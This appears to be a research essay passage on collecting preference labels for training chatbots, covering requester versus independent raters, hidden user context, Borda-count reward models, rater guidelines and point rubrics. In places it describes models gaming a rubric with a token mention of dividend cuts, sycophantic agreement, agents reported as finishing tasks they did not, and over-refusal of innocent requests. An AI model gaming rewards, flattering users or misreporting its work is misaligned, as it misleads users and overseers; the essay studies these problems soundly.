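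Thomas and colleagues also point to a misunderstanding that more labels would not fix. Someone who searches for a bank's name usually wants the bank's website, but a labeller who doesn't realise this might give full marks to an encyclopaedia article about the bank. But even a perfect hired labeller could not reliably match the labels of the person who searched if that person would not give the same labels twice. In an earlier study that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document for a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

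A more recent comparison concerns AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, but its users are simulated. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays one of 44 invented people, asks an agent for help and rates the result from 1 to 5. Two human annotators matched the simulated user's rating exactly in about 37% of cases. Random guessing would match 20% of the time, though even a one-point difference counts as a miss. The larger problem is that no real user rated the results. The annotators may have misjudged the user, or the language model may have misjudged how such a user would feel. Li, Cao and colleagues warn that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback from real people.

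Language models can also act as outside annotators by predicting real users' reactions. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad responses, the best model that Hong and colleagues tested without task-specific training was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the responses users had liked but only 61.5% of those they had disliked, and all 26 models were similarly biased towards positive predictions. Some of the negative labels were inferred from behaviour, such as a user repeating a question, so errors in the labels may explain part of the shortfall. A model that the researchers trained on user feedback caught 72.4% of the bad responses, although its overall accuracy rose only to 77.2%. AI graders that stand in for users are therefore likely to overestimate user approval, but training on users' own labels can partly correct this.

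### What the disagreements are about

Whether the requester's view is worth collecting depends on what outsiders disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pair of answers. Leaving aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

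| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Can the requester settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Yes |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Yes |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Yes |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Yes |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Mostly |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Often not |

The last column is an inference, not part of the study. One disputed prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described such a server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. The person who typed the prompt knows which they wanted, but annotators may never agree. Likewise, someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift knows whether they wanted the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

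Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects real differences between people rather than careless work. If so, a majority vote among hired annotators replaces the requester's preference with the most common one. But the requester's judgment applies only to their own prompt, because identical prompts from different people can call for different answers, as with the calculus students.

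Users know why they asked a question, but this does little to help them spot mistakes in the answer, and they often ask because they don't know.

### What requesters miss

When Bai and colleagues collected preference data at Anthropic, they told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, although a single click would have exposed the problem and few other errors are so easy to find.

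One test pair in the same study asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests an internet search. The other is fluent and detailed, but says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. The reward models trained on the workers' choices scored the fluent answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, and the reward models had trained only on text from AI systems, so unfamiliar material may partly explain the failure. But a person who needs the explanation is unlikely to notice the wrong numbers, since someone who knows the right ones, such as a political scientist, has no need to ask.

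When an agent acts on somebody's behalf, the requester may not know whether it did the job. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users believed that the agent had finished 56% of the action tasks that an automatic checker marked as failed. After they saw what had changed on the website, the figure fell to 27%. Some of the disagreement arose because the checker marked tasks as failed when the agent had stopped at a draft, as the user had asked. The ratings also came from a language model, but a real user who reads "your booking is confirmed" and doesn't open the booking page also doesn't know whether the booking was made.

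### The author-coupling conjecture

Requesters may also already hold the mistaken beliefs that an answer contains. Shapira and colleagues use the term "author-coupled labelling" for cases where the person who supplies the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent labelling does.

Shapira and colleagues start from prompts that reveal a false belief, and from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. A rater might choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same belief and think the answer is right. The paper calls the second reason self-agreement. A rater who wrote the prompt holds the belief it reveals, while an independent rater shares that belief only some of the time.

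Suppose a rater who holds the false belief picks the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and a rater who doesn't picks it 30% of the time, out of politeness or haste. If a share s of independent raters hold the belief, the agreeing answer wins with probability

$$P = 0.8s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.5s$$

With author-coupled labelling, s is 1, so the agreeing answer wins 80% of the time and gets a reward 1.39 higher than the correction. If a quarter of independent raters share the mistake, the agreeing answer wins 42.5% of the time and its reward is 0.30 lower than the correction's. If 60% of them share it, the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time and its reward is 0.41 higher. The break-even point in this example is 40%, so independent raters are a good defence against unusual mistakes but not against popular misconceptions.

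The effect may be smaller in practice for several reasons. A contractor who invents a prompt may not hold the belief expressed in it. A user with money or health at stake may welcome a correction that an indifferent contractor would find rude. And to the extent that raters choose agreement out of kindness, using independent raters would not remove the problem.

The experiments by Shapira and colleagues don't settle the question because they score agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, without varying who labelled the training data. In a direct test, people would write questions that reveal their beliefs, and each question writer and an unconnected rater would then label the same pairs of answers. Researchers could train one reward model on each set of labels and check whether the one trained on the question writers' labels favours agreement more. Comparing InstructGPT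 with Anthropic's early models would be a poor substitute, because the two projects also differed in their prompts, instructions and underlying models.

The conjecture is plausible, and the self-agreement argument is sound but limited. It is unclear how many prompts reveal a false belief that their author actually holds, and how often other raters share that belief.

### Dividing the judgement

A sensible response is to have requesters judge whether an answer fits their purpose and qualified outsiders judge whether it is true, instead of asking one person for an overall verdict. This proposal is based on reasoning about what each group is in a position to know, not on an experimental result, and it would be worth testing against a single overall vote.

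Suppose a gardener with a glut of green beans asks how to preserve them in jars using a large pot of boiling water.

- **Answer A** is four sentences long and says to boil the filled jars for half an hour.
- **Answer B** is a page long and explains, correctly, that plain green beans need a pressure canner, because boiling water does not get hot enough to destroy the spores that cause botulism. It then gives pressure settings by altitude.

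The gardener, who owns a pot but no pressure canner, chooses A over B. A food safety specialist marks A as false and dangerous and B as true.

Both labels have a true basis, since B is a poor fit for somebody without the equipment and A could poison the family. Suppose 80 of 100 gardeners in this position would choose A. A reward model fitted to their votes would score A 1.39 higher than B. If engineers subtract a fixed penalty from the scores of false answers, the penalty must exceed 1.39 to put B ahead. For a danger like botulism, it is safer to discard false answers first and use the gardeners' votes to rank the rest.

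Recording only that B beats A would also lose information, and the reward model might learn that people want a page of pressure settings. Keeping the two labels separate lets it learn that A is inaccurate and that B doesn't suit the user. It can then score a third answer above both, one that explains in three sentences that boiling water isn't safe for plain beans and suggests freezing or pickling them.

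The specialist should get a narrow question, such as "Is anything in this answer false or unsafe?", which covers what the requester cannot judge. The clinicians' votes studied by Elhassan and colleagues suggest that an expert asked for an overall preference will also respond to length and clarity, which the requester judges in this arrangement. The specialist also needs expertise in the subject at hand. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. This avoids bad labels but leaves gaps on harder subjects, where users most need someone to check the answers.

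Cost limits how often a lab can do all this. Bing's approach suggests that a lab could save money by collecting careful labels from a modest number of real requesters and using them to choose and audit cheaper labellers, human or AI. The requesters' labels then serve as a standard for whether a response fits what the requester wanted, and a smaller set of expert checks can serve as a standard for whether it is true.

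The division works best when the truth of a claim doesn't depend on who is asking. Canning beans in boiling water is unsafe for everyone. But whether utility shares are "a fine first step" depends on the retired teacher's other income, savings and debts, so a financial expert can't judge even the truth of that claim without facts that only the teacher has.

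## Telling raters what the user needs to get from the answer

A rater usually sees a prompt and two answers and has to guess everything else about the user. Most of the missing facts wouldn't change the rater's choice, but some would reverse it.

| What the rater doesn't know | Prompt | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How do antibiotics work against bacteria? | A pharmacist learns nothing from an explanation written for a child |
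| Health | Is coffee good for you? | Someone with high blood pressure needs a warning that others can skip |
| Location | How much should I tip? | Customs differ from country to country |
| Purpose | Write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza | A nutrition class calls for vitamins, a business contest for sales |
| Earlier conversation | What should I cook tonight? | The user mentioned a nut allergy yesterday |

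*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to explain what preference labels leave out. A value judgement is "basic" if it applies in all conceivable circumstances. Many judgements about chatbot answers are not basic, because they rest on assumptions about who is asking. The rater makes those assumptions without stating them, and the label doesn't record them.

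Prompts that need more context are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test chatbots. Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of them, or 53%, needed more context.

### What changes when raters know more

Malaviya and colleagues supplied the context as follow-up questions with answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, for example, an AI model wrote questions about the budget, the activities and who was travelling, with several possible answers to each. One answer per question was then picked so that together they described a single plausible person. Human and AI evaluators compared pairs of chatbot responses with and without this context.

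Agreement among the AI judges rose by about 3 to 10 percentage points. Among the human evaluators it mostly rose by 3 to 5 points, and the one larger rise, of nearly 9, was the only statistically significant one. Agreement here is the share of votes that match the majority, so even three people choosing at random would average 75% if they never declared a tie, and 63% if they declared one a third of the time. Without context, the human evaluators scored between 66% and 71%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

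Context also reversed some rankings of chatbots. These are the human verdicts on one pair:

| Who saw the context | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Evaluators only | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Evaluators and chatbots | 53% | 33% | 14% |

The AI judges switched to preferring GPT-4o once they had the context themselves, but people switched only when the chatbots had it too. So the human reversal probably reflects GPT-4o's skill at adapting to a user rather than evaluators having misjudged its generic answers. Evaluators with context did give somewhat different reasons, citing style, length and other surface features 5 to 7 points less often.

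### Advice that is safe for most people

Missing context matters most when an answer suits most users and endangers a few. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safe for Whom?*, using questions about health and money. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded each other, such as debt, isolation and illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the same answers for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for the person in each profile.

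Average scores for a generic user ranged from 4.6 to 5.1 across the three models and two subjects, roughly "safe" on the scale. Scores for low-vulnerability users were slightly higher, at 5.1 to 5.8. Scores for highly vulnerable users were much lower, at 2.8 to 3.2, or "somewhat unsafe".

One user asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends a calorie deficit, regular weigh-ins and waist measurements, which is ordinary advice. But the user's profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia, and such tracking could trigger a relapse. The answer refers people with a history of disordered eating to a professional, but only after all the instructions.

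A second case is less convincing. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues fault the answer for suggesting a savings account, which might pay 4% while the debt costs over 20%. But the answer suggests the account as a place to keep the money while the worker decides, and then recommends paying off expensive debt.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because no human experts checked the judge's scores. The judge's instructions allowed it to take a point off for highly vulnerable users, which could account for up to half of the two-point drop. The direction of the gap is easier to believe, since the anorexia case shows how good general advice can hurt a particular person.

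Including five personal facts about the user in the prompt raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The top five facts that ordinary users said they would disclose shared an average of 4.5 items with the professionals' top five on health questions and 3.75 on financial questions, so the problem was not that people would mention the wrong facts. What they actually type may differ.

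### How a reward model combines different users

Raters who know what each user needs will sometimes give opposite labels to the same pair of answers for different users. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the answers has to combine those labels into one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information hidden context and prove that a standard reward model combines the labels by Borda count, a voting rule.

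An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the pool of possible answers A:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

With unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a flexible enough model, one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher, where each answer is counted as beating itself half the time.

Suppose answer P is worth +1 to 60% of the people who send a prompt and harms the other 40%, at −10 each. Answer Q is worth 0 to everyone. P's expected value is

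$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -3.4$$

so Q is much better on average. Raters who picture the typical asker will still prefer P, because the typical asker belongs to the 60%. Letting the askers vote doesn't help either. If each picks what is better for them, P wins 60% of the votes. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, against 0.45 for Q, and a reward model scores it ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher. The votes would be the same if the harm were −1,000. Under strong optimisation pressure (β = 0.1), a policy that started out giving the two answers equally often would give P 98% of the time.

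If P harms between 9% and 50% of askers, the majority picks it even though it does more harm than good. P wins the vote unless it harms more than half of askers, but it is the better answer on average only if it harms fewer than one in eleven (about 9%).

The result also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool also includes answer R, a slightly worse copy of Q that is worth −0.1 to everyone. Q beats R every time, which raises Q's Borda count to (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.63, while P's is about 0.57. The reward model now ranks Q first, but for a reason unrelated to the harm.

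Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. It learns from their votes to say less about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users then have a few lines less to read, but low-income users miss information they need to afford college.

Borda count ranks answers by expected value when the hidden facts add the same kind of random variation to every answer, and its low weight on extreme preferences can be useful when a small group makes dangerous demands. But no method that uses only comparisons can always recover expected value. If P's harm were −0.1 instead of −10, its expected value would be +0.56 and P would be the better answer instead of a much worse one, but the votes would still split 60–40.

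This argument assumes that people always vote for what is better for them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that people choose with some randomness, but more decisively when more is at stake. If each asker follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values, the 60% choose P only 73% of the time and the 40% almost never do. P then gets 44% of the votes and loses, as it should. But votes become a less reliable guide when both sides feel strongly. If P were worth +3 to the majority, it would win 57% of the votes despite an expected value of −2.2. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method loses some average value in the worst case, and that standard RLHF can lose far more than this unavoidable amount. Their more hopeful result also requires the affected people to do the voting, whereas hired raters who picture the typical asker have nothing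 at stake.

### Attaching the relevant facts

The most direct fix is to attach the user's profile or purpose to the prompt. The rater, the reward model and the policy must all receive it, or it becomes hidden context again. The policy can then give P to the 60% and Q to the rest, for an average of +0.6.

Some evidence suggests that models answer more safely when they have this information. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports that eight models that handle images and text scored higher on all five of its safety measures when given background information. One of these measures is personalisation itself, so part of the gain follows from the scoring. *CASTLE* (2026) found higher average safety scores when six models received student profiles.

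Reward models don't always use the facts they receive. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which each prompt has two answers and two contexts, and swapping the context reverses the preference. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and people agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small check. Given a short description of the user's situation, GPT-4 Turbo chose the intended answer 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing without context. A much smaller reward model also scored 75%, which rose to 96% after training on similar examples.

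Gains on real prompts were smaller. The trained model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes rose only from 77% to 78% when it was given GPT-4's guess at the context. Some models also kept their usual preferences when instructed otherwise. When asked to rate bad answers highly, Llama 3 8B Instruct still favoured the normally preferred answer on 70% of Arena prompts.

A full profile can also cause problems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models user profiles and memories of past chats. The models brought up irrelevant personal details, left out useful options and agreed with users too readily, with average declines of 46%, 42% and 62% on measures of the three problems. The effect on agreement may vary by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement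 but found no such increase from user context in GPT 5.1. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, add that raw profiles make standard reward models less accurate because their training data contained no such profiles.

These results favour attaching a few relevant facts over a full profile. For the retired teacher, these might be the size of the pension, the savings and when the money is needed. Since users and professionals largely agree on which facts matter, a short form could collect them.

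### Letting the model ask first

The model can also ask for the missing fact, but ordinary labelling may discourage this. A rater who compares a clarifying question with a full answer sees only one reply that looks finished. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chatbots so often guess what an ambiguous request means. They propose that raters answer the question and read the model's next reply before choosing, which is a small step towards rewarding whole conversations.

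The researchers tested the idea on short factual questions, with simulated users in place of raters. When a clarifying question and a direct answer satisfied equally many users, the researchers preferred the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. On a measure of how well the final answers matched what each user wanted, models trained this way scored 4 to 5 points higher than models trained on standard labels. However, simulated users never lose patience, and the researchers told them which answer they wanted. A real user may give up or may not understand the clarifying question.

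Replacing the raters with AI judges might not remove the bias against asking clarifying questions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to underspecified prompts. Clarifying questions averaged 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several interpretations.

### Modelling disagreement and individual users

When nobody collects the context, a reward model can at least estimate how much people's scores for an answer would vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by giving each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s instead of a single score. In the simplest version,

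$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a warning that the best answer may depend on something outside the data, and engineers can subtract a penalty for it.

They tried this on Anthropic data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with no labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts. A version that estimated the spread and penalised it reduced this to 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

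Detecting disagreement on ordinary prompts is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided raters as on pairs that didn't. Their best alternative scored 0.65 at telling the two kinds of pair apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More fundamentally, the spread has to come from disagreement. If every rater pictures the typical asker, they all choose P, and the estimate gives no warning.

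Another option is to model each user separately. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a profile of each of five simulated users from a sample of that user's choices, then used the profile to predict the user's other choices. Accuracy was 53% without a profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32, and 80% with the user's true profile.

Ma and colleagues had less success with reward models built for personalisation. These scored between 49% and 68% on pairs of good answers that differed in how well they met one person's stated needs, while the best general model scored 76% without a user profile. The test included only one question per user, which put the personalised methods that learn from several at a disadvantage.

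Personal reward models also learn from labels that may record what a user likes rather than what the user needs. The method in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) needs the user's own choices between answers, and the paper warns that personalised AI will learn to say what the user most wants to hear. If the teacher has always picked cheerful answers about money, a personal reward model will predict that the teacher will pick a cheerful one again.

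### Private, invented and mistaken profiles

If labs attach real profiles, raters will see strangers' debts and illnesses. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) calls for consent, secure handling and user control over storing, changing and deleting such data. It calls for the same protections for a system's guesses about a user, which can be as revealing as the conversations behind them. Labs can remove names and home towns with little effect on the label's quality. But in the weight-loss case, the rater needs to know about the anorexia, which is the fact the user would most want to keep private.

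Invented profiles avoid this problem, and most of the studies above rely on them. They can show that a fact would reverse a preference, but not how many real users the fact applies to. If P harms 40% of real askers but only 5% of the invented ones, its expected value on the invented group is 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45, so P looks like the better answer. Invented details can also be implausible or irrelevant. When Malaviya and colleagues asked people to check their material, a majority of the checkers judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

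Real profiles can be wrong as well. People misjudge their own health, leave out embarrassing facts or forget to update a form. Pitis and colleagues give a bound that separates this error from the reward model's own. Write Δ for the true difference in value between two answers, Δ̂ for the model's estimate of it, c for the user's true context and ĉ for the one on file:

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

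The first term on the right is the model's error when it has the right context, and the second is the change that the wrong context makes. Suppose the cheerful answer is worth 2 less to the teacher than the careful one, and the model would estimate 1.5 less with the right facts. An old form lists a large pension for the teacher, so the model instead scores the cheerful answer 1 higher than the careful one. The total error is 3, of which 2.5 comes from the form.

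Wrong answers from the people at risk can cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose the model asks every user whether they belong to the group that P harms, and a share e of that group wrongly says no. The average value is then 0.6 − 4e, which falls below zero once e passes 15%. Giving everyone Q without asking would then be better.

A model can give a conditional answer without a profile of the user. For example, the weight-loss plan could have opened by telling anyone with a history of eating disorders not to follow it. That warning would protect only the users who recognise themselves in it, and raters who imagine a typical user may mark the answer down for including it unless they know whom the warning is for.

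## Writing guidelines that define the user's real interest

A rater who knows all about the retired teacher's pension and savings still has to decide whether a warm answer is better than a worrying one. Labs try to settle such questions with rater guidelines, which replace "Which do you like?" with a stated standard and specify which criterion takes priority when two conflict. The priority rule probably affects more labels than the stated standard does. Nearly all guidelines call for answers that are both helpful and true, so raters mostly need guidance when one answer is more pleasant and the other more accurate.

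Search engines faced this problem before chatbots did. Google pays raters to judge search results on a "Needs Met" scale, from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, a search marketer's account of doing the job, quotes the instruction to consider "how helpful and satisfying the result is for the users". Raters therefore judge on users' behalf, and Google's guidelines cover searches that have several possible meanings or depend on the user's location. Some searches can't have a "Fully Meets" result. Raters also score page quality separately, so a satisfying page from a poor source still loses marks for quality.

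A page can satisfy a user with a comforting falsehood, so "satisfying" doesn't mean the same thing as "in the user's informed interest." Google has some protection against flaws in its standard because the ratings help it evaluate its ranking systems but don't directly influence ranking (Google, 2023). In preference-based training, however, the reward model is trained directly on the labels.

### What labs told their raters

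OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues explained each word with examples. A helpful answer addresses the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and doesn't ramble or invent facts about the user's situation. A truthful answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" corrects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

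OpenAI evaluated its finished model by a different order of priorities from the one its reward model had learned. Raters labelling the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that doing so during training would have required hard decisions about when the model should refuse a request, and that the model might have learned to refuse innocent ones.

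As an exception, the final instructions let raters choose a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This question puts them in the user's place, but it also lets their own tastes influence the choice again.

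In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave raters more freedom, largely letting them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one. Raters also had a page of longer instructions, which compared a good assistant to a friend or an expert. They were to favour empathy when someone describes a personal difficulty, and a concise answer when someone wants something practical. On important or sensitive questions, they were to favour humility and a suggestion to see an expert. If both answers had serious problems, they were to choose a button near the middle of the scale. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference, so raters could use these buttons to avoid rewarding either answer.

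The longer page also warned raters that the model often made up web addresses. The dead links in Anthropic's data suggest that a warning doesn't ensure that raters will check.

NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 are much more detailed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how more than 6,400 annotators compared over 40,000 pairs of answers. Annotators first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as missing information or a failure to address a false premise. They were then supposed to rank the two answers by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, using length and complexity only to break ties. If two answers seemed equally good, annotators were supposed to slightly favour the shorter one.

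Correctness depended on how important the errors were, not how many there were. In one example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets both right but names the wrong team. This is a sensible rule for users, who mostly want to know who won.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. The researchers divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". In one task, a rater was given one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. In another, raters chose the best of several replies without reference to the rules. The researchers trained one reward model on these choices and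 another to predict rule violations.

### One pair of answers under three guidelines

The teacher's two answers show how much the order of priorities can matter. A rater who reads both will learn about the company's earlier dividend cuts from the careful answer.

| Guideline | What decides the comparison | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Helpfulness comes first | Cheerful, if "helpful" means encouraging |
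| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Truthfulness and harmlessness come first, especially when the stakes are high | Careful |
| HelpSteer3 | Annotators skip requests for financial advice | None |

The first row depends on how a rater reads "helpful". A rater who takes it to mean informative would choose the careful answer even under the training instructions. A rater who takes it to mean actionable, another reading that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, might choose whichever answer explains how to buy the shares.

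The second row leaves less room for interpretation. The cheerful answer misleads the teacher by leaving out the dividend cuts, and a person's retirement income is surely high-stakes, although OpenAI's list of examples doesn't mention investments.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines give "Which stock should I invest in?" as an example of a question annotators should skip. Annotators should also skip requests for medical, legal and insurance advice, even in a fictional setting. NVIDIA thus avoided collecting unreliable labels on these subjects, but a reward model trained on the data must score answers about them using what it learned elsewhere. If annotators generally preferred clear and encouraging answers about cooking and travel, the model may also give higher scores to encouraging answers about shares.

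### When one rule competes with many

Sparrow had a rule against offering financial advice, though it could answer general questions about investment. The cheerful answer appears to break this rule because it recommends the shares, while the careful answer doesn't if it sticks to the company's record. Whether this difference changes the outcome depends on how engineers combine the rule with the raters' preferences.

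When Sparrow chose among several possible replies, it used a formula equivalent to

$$\text{score} = \sigma(r - \bar r)\,\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The second factor is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so each rule counts for only a small part of it.

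Suppose the careful answer has an average preference score and the cheerful one scores 0.85 higher, the gap that corresponds to a 70–30 split among raters. Both have a 95% chance of following each of the 23 rules, except that the cheerful answer has only a 5% chance of following the one on financial advice. Then

$$\text{cheerful} \approx 0.70 \times 0.84 \approx 0.59, \qquad \text{careful} = 0.50 \times 0.95 \approx 0.48$$

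The cheerful answer wins although it almost certainly breaks a rule. It would stop winning only if its estimated chance of following that rule fell to about 0.04%. If engineers multiplied the probabilities together without taking the 23rd root, the careful answer would win, scoring about 0.15 to the cheerful answer's 0.01. Whether a written prohibition works as an absolute bar or a mild discouragement can therefore depend on a detail of the formula that raters never see.

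Glaese and colleagues found that training Sparrow on preferences alone made it more popular but also more likely to break rules, while adding the rule scores reduced violations. People who tried to make the best version break a given rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. But training didn't reduce violations of the rules on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this is because the model often found convincing web pages to support such advice, and because they had collected too little data on some rules. They also point out that many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked on the rules and so may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke them.

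### Rubrics with points

A rubric goes further than a general guideline by listing what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots released in 2025, is a prominent example. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging a chatbot's next reply. Each criterion describes something the reply should or shouldn't do and carries between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides whether the reply meets each one, and the score is

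$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned, including penalties}}{\text{total of all positive points}}$$

The same calculation can supply a reward during training. Engineers can instead give the whole list to an AI judge and ask for a single overall score. This lets the judge consider how the criteria interact, but makes the result harder to audit.

A financial adviser might write this rubric for the teacher's question:

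| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Mentions the past dividend cuts | +8 |
| Discusses how much the teacher depends on the income | +5 |
| Is friendly and easy to follow | +3 |
| Recommends the shares without mentioning any risk | −6 |

The positive points total 16. The cheerful answer gets 3 points for its tone and loses 6 for ignoring the risk, so it scores −19%. The careful answer gets 8 points for mentioning the cuts. If the grader finds it too dry to earn the friendliness points, it scores 50%. So far the rubric ranks the two answers correctly.

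Suppose the model learns to write: "The company has trimmed its dividend a couple of times, but don't let that put you off!" This answer mentions the cuts, keeps its friendly tone and avoids the penalty, so it scores 11 out of 16, or 69%. It outscores the careful answer while giving the teacher almost the same bad advice as before. The first criterion was easy to meet because it required only a mention. A better version would give the 8 points only to an answer that explains why the cuts matter to somebody who needs the income.

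Specific criteria are also open to some interpretation. OpenAI compared its AI grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who judged whether replies met shared criteria. The grader scored about 0.71 on macro F1, an average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" cases, where 1 is perfect. In five of the seven subject areas, it matched the other physicians' judgements better than the average physician did. This suggests an AI model can apply a medical rubric about as consistently as a typical doctor. The comparison doesn't show that patients who follow high-scoring answers do better, which would depend on whether the physicians chose the right criteria.

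### Published behaviour documents as grading standards

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave. Human raters or AI graders could apply some passages almost as written. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question. A grader can test this by asking the same question neutrally and then with the user's opinion attached. OpenAI also wants the model to act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise when a user asks for criticism. That is harder to grade because someone has to decide how much praise the work deserves.

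The version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026 is closer to the idea of informed interest. In it, Anthropic asks its Claude models to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should treat them differently from someone who has said they want to improve.

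"What the user would endorse on reflection" is a good standard for the calculus students, but a grader who sees only "Solve this integral" can't apply it without user context or permission to mark the two replies as tied. Otherwise, the grader judges by what they think a sensible student ought to want.

### Do raters agree more with clearer rules?

The most direct evidence comes from Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues asked raters whether Sparrow had broken any of several specific rules about harm and, for the same conversations, whether it had said anything harmful. Raters agreed more about the specific rules. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general question. The 95% confidence intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) were close but did not overlap.

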